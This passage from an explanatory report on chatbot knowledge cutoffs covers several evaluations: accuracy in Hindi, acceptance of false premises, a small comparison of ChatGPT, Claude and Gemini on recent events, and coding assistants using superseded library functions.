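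All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they often relied on English sources that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English sources put it at 10% to 12%. Suzgun and colleagues sent all questions from the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

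Chatbots can also make the opposite error and accept false claims. In a separate test, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each question, for instance by attributing a figure to the Heritage Foundation that the article had attributed to another organisation. Accuracy fell from 96% to 70% for Grok 4 and from 88% to 19% for GPT-5, which accepted 64% of the false premises. Making chatbots accept surprising claims more readily might have prevented the denials about Maduro, but it would probably make these errors more common. A chatbot needs to check a surprising premise against current sources before accepting or rejecting it.

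### A small comparison from September 2026

*Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (Tom's Guide) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions about recent events and products. By the author's grading, ChatGPT got all five right, Gemini four and Claude two. All three correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup and described what Apple had added to its Siri assistant.

Claude named the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest phone, although the iPhone 18 Pro was out, and its answers didn't reflect that Google Home supported AI systems from other companies. The article states that search was enabled but doesn't show whether Claude used it for these answers, so it is unclear which step failed.

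Claude's third error probably had a different cause. When asked for the newest flagship Claude model, it named Claude Opus 5 but also mentioned the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The author identifies the chatbot as "Claude 4.6", an older version that could only have learned about Fable 5.1 from information newer than its training data. So it seems to have found a current source and misinterpreted it. The question was also ambiguous, because "flagship" could mean the most capable model or the main public one.

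Five questions are far too few to rank the chatbots. The author reported no repeat runs and mostly did not give the model versions. But the comparison shows that outdated answers still occur in products with search, even though the newest models have knowledge cutoffs only months before their release. A recent cutoff helps little with questions about a phone announced last week, and stated cutoffs are not always reliable.

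### Superseded functions in code

Google's developer documentation warns that coding assistants often suggest discontinued models and older libraries because of their training cutoffs. Libraries are collections of ready-made functions, and when a library's developers rename or remove a function, code that uses the old version may stop working. For example, code that called scipy.histogram now has to call numpy.histogram.

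In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether information in the prompt corrects outdated answers. They collected 270 changes made to popular Python libraries after December 2023 and asked 11 models with earlier cutoffs to write code for each. The prompt contained the new information, so the models did not have to search for it. One version of the prompt had only a short note about the change, and another added the official documentation.

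With the note alone, 75% of the code at least partly adopted the change, and 43% of that code ran. With the documentation, these figures rose to 93% and 66%. Multiplying each pair of figures shows that roughly 32% of all the code both adopted the change at least partly and ran with the note, compared with 62% with the documentation. Code that runs can still give wrong results, so the share of fully correct code may be lower.

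The models did worse on changes to existing functions than on replacements or new functions, possibly because changing one detail of a familiar pattern is harder than using a different function. More information did not always help. For changes to existing functions, 42% of CodeLlama-13B's code ran with the note, but only 14% ran with the documentation.

Ashik and colleagues then told the models to reason first and check their code against the documentation. With these instructions, about 74% of the code that adopted the change ran, up from 66%. Of the 2,970 pieces of code, 195 ignored the change, and only about 32 of those used just the old function. Another 781 adopted the change but failed to run, often because of incorrect arguments. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from using the new information incorrectly, although some of the incorrect arguments may have come from the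 old version.

All 11 models are old by current standards. Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* describes a test of newer models on 117 tasks that involved Google's own libraries. Google gave the models a "skill", a package of current instructions and sample code. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success rate from 28.2% to 96.6%, while older models gained far less. Google designed both the skill and the test, so the result may not apply to other libraries, but it suggests that recent models can make good use of clear, current documentation.

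Many projects run on older versions of a library, so the newest documentation can be the wrong source. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code for a specified version. In one example, the coding assistant Zencoder could search the web but still failed to use the right function for a mathematical calculation. The correct choice depended on whether the installed version of PyTorch included that function, so an assistant also had to check that a source applied to the user's version.
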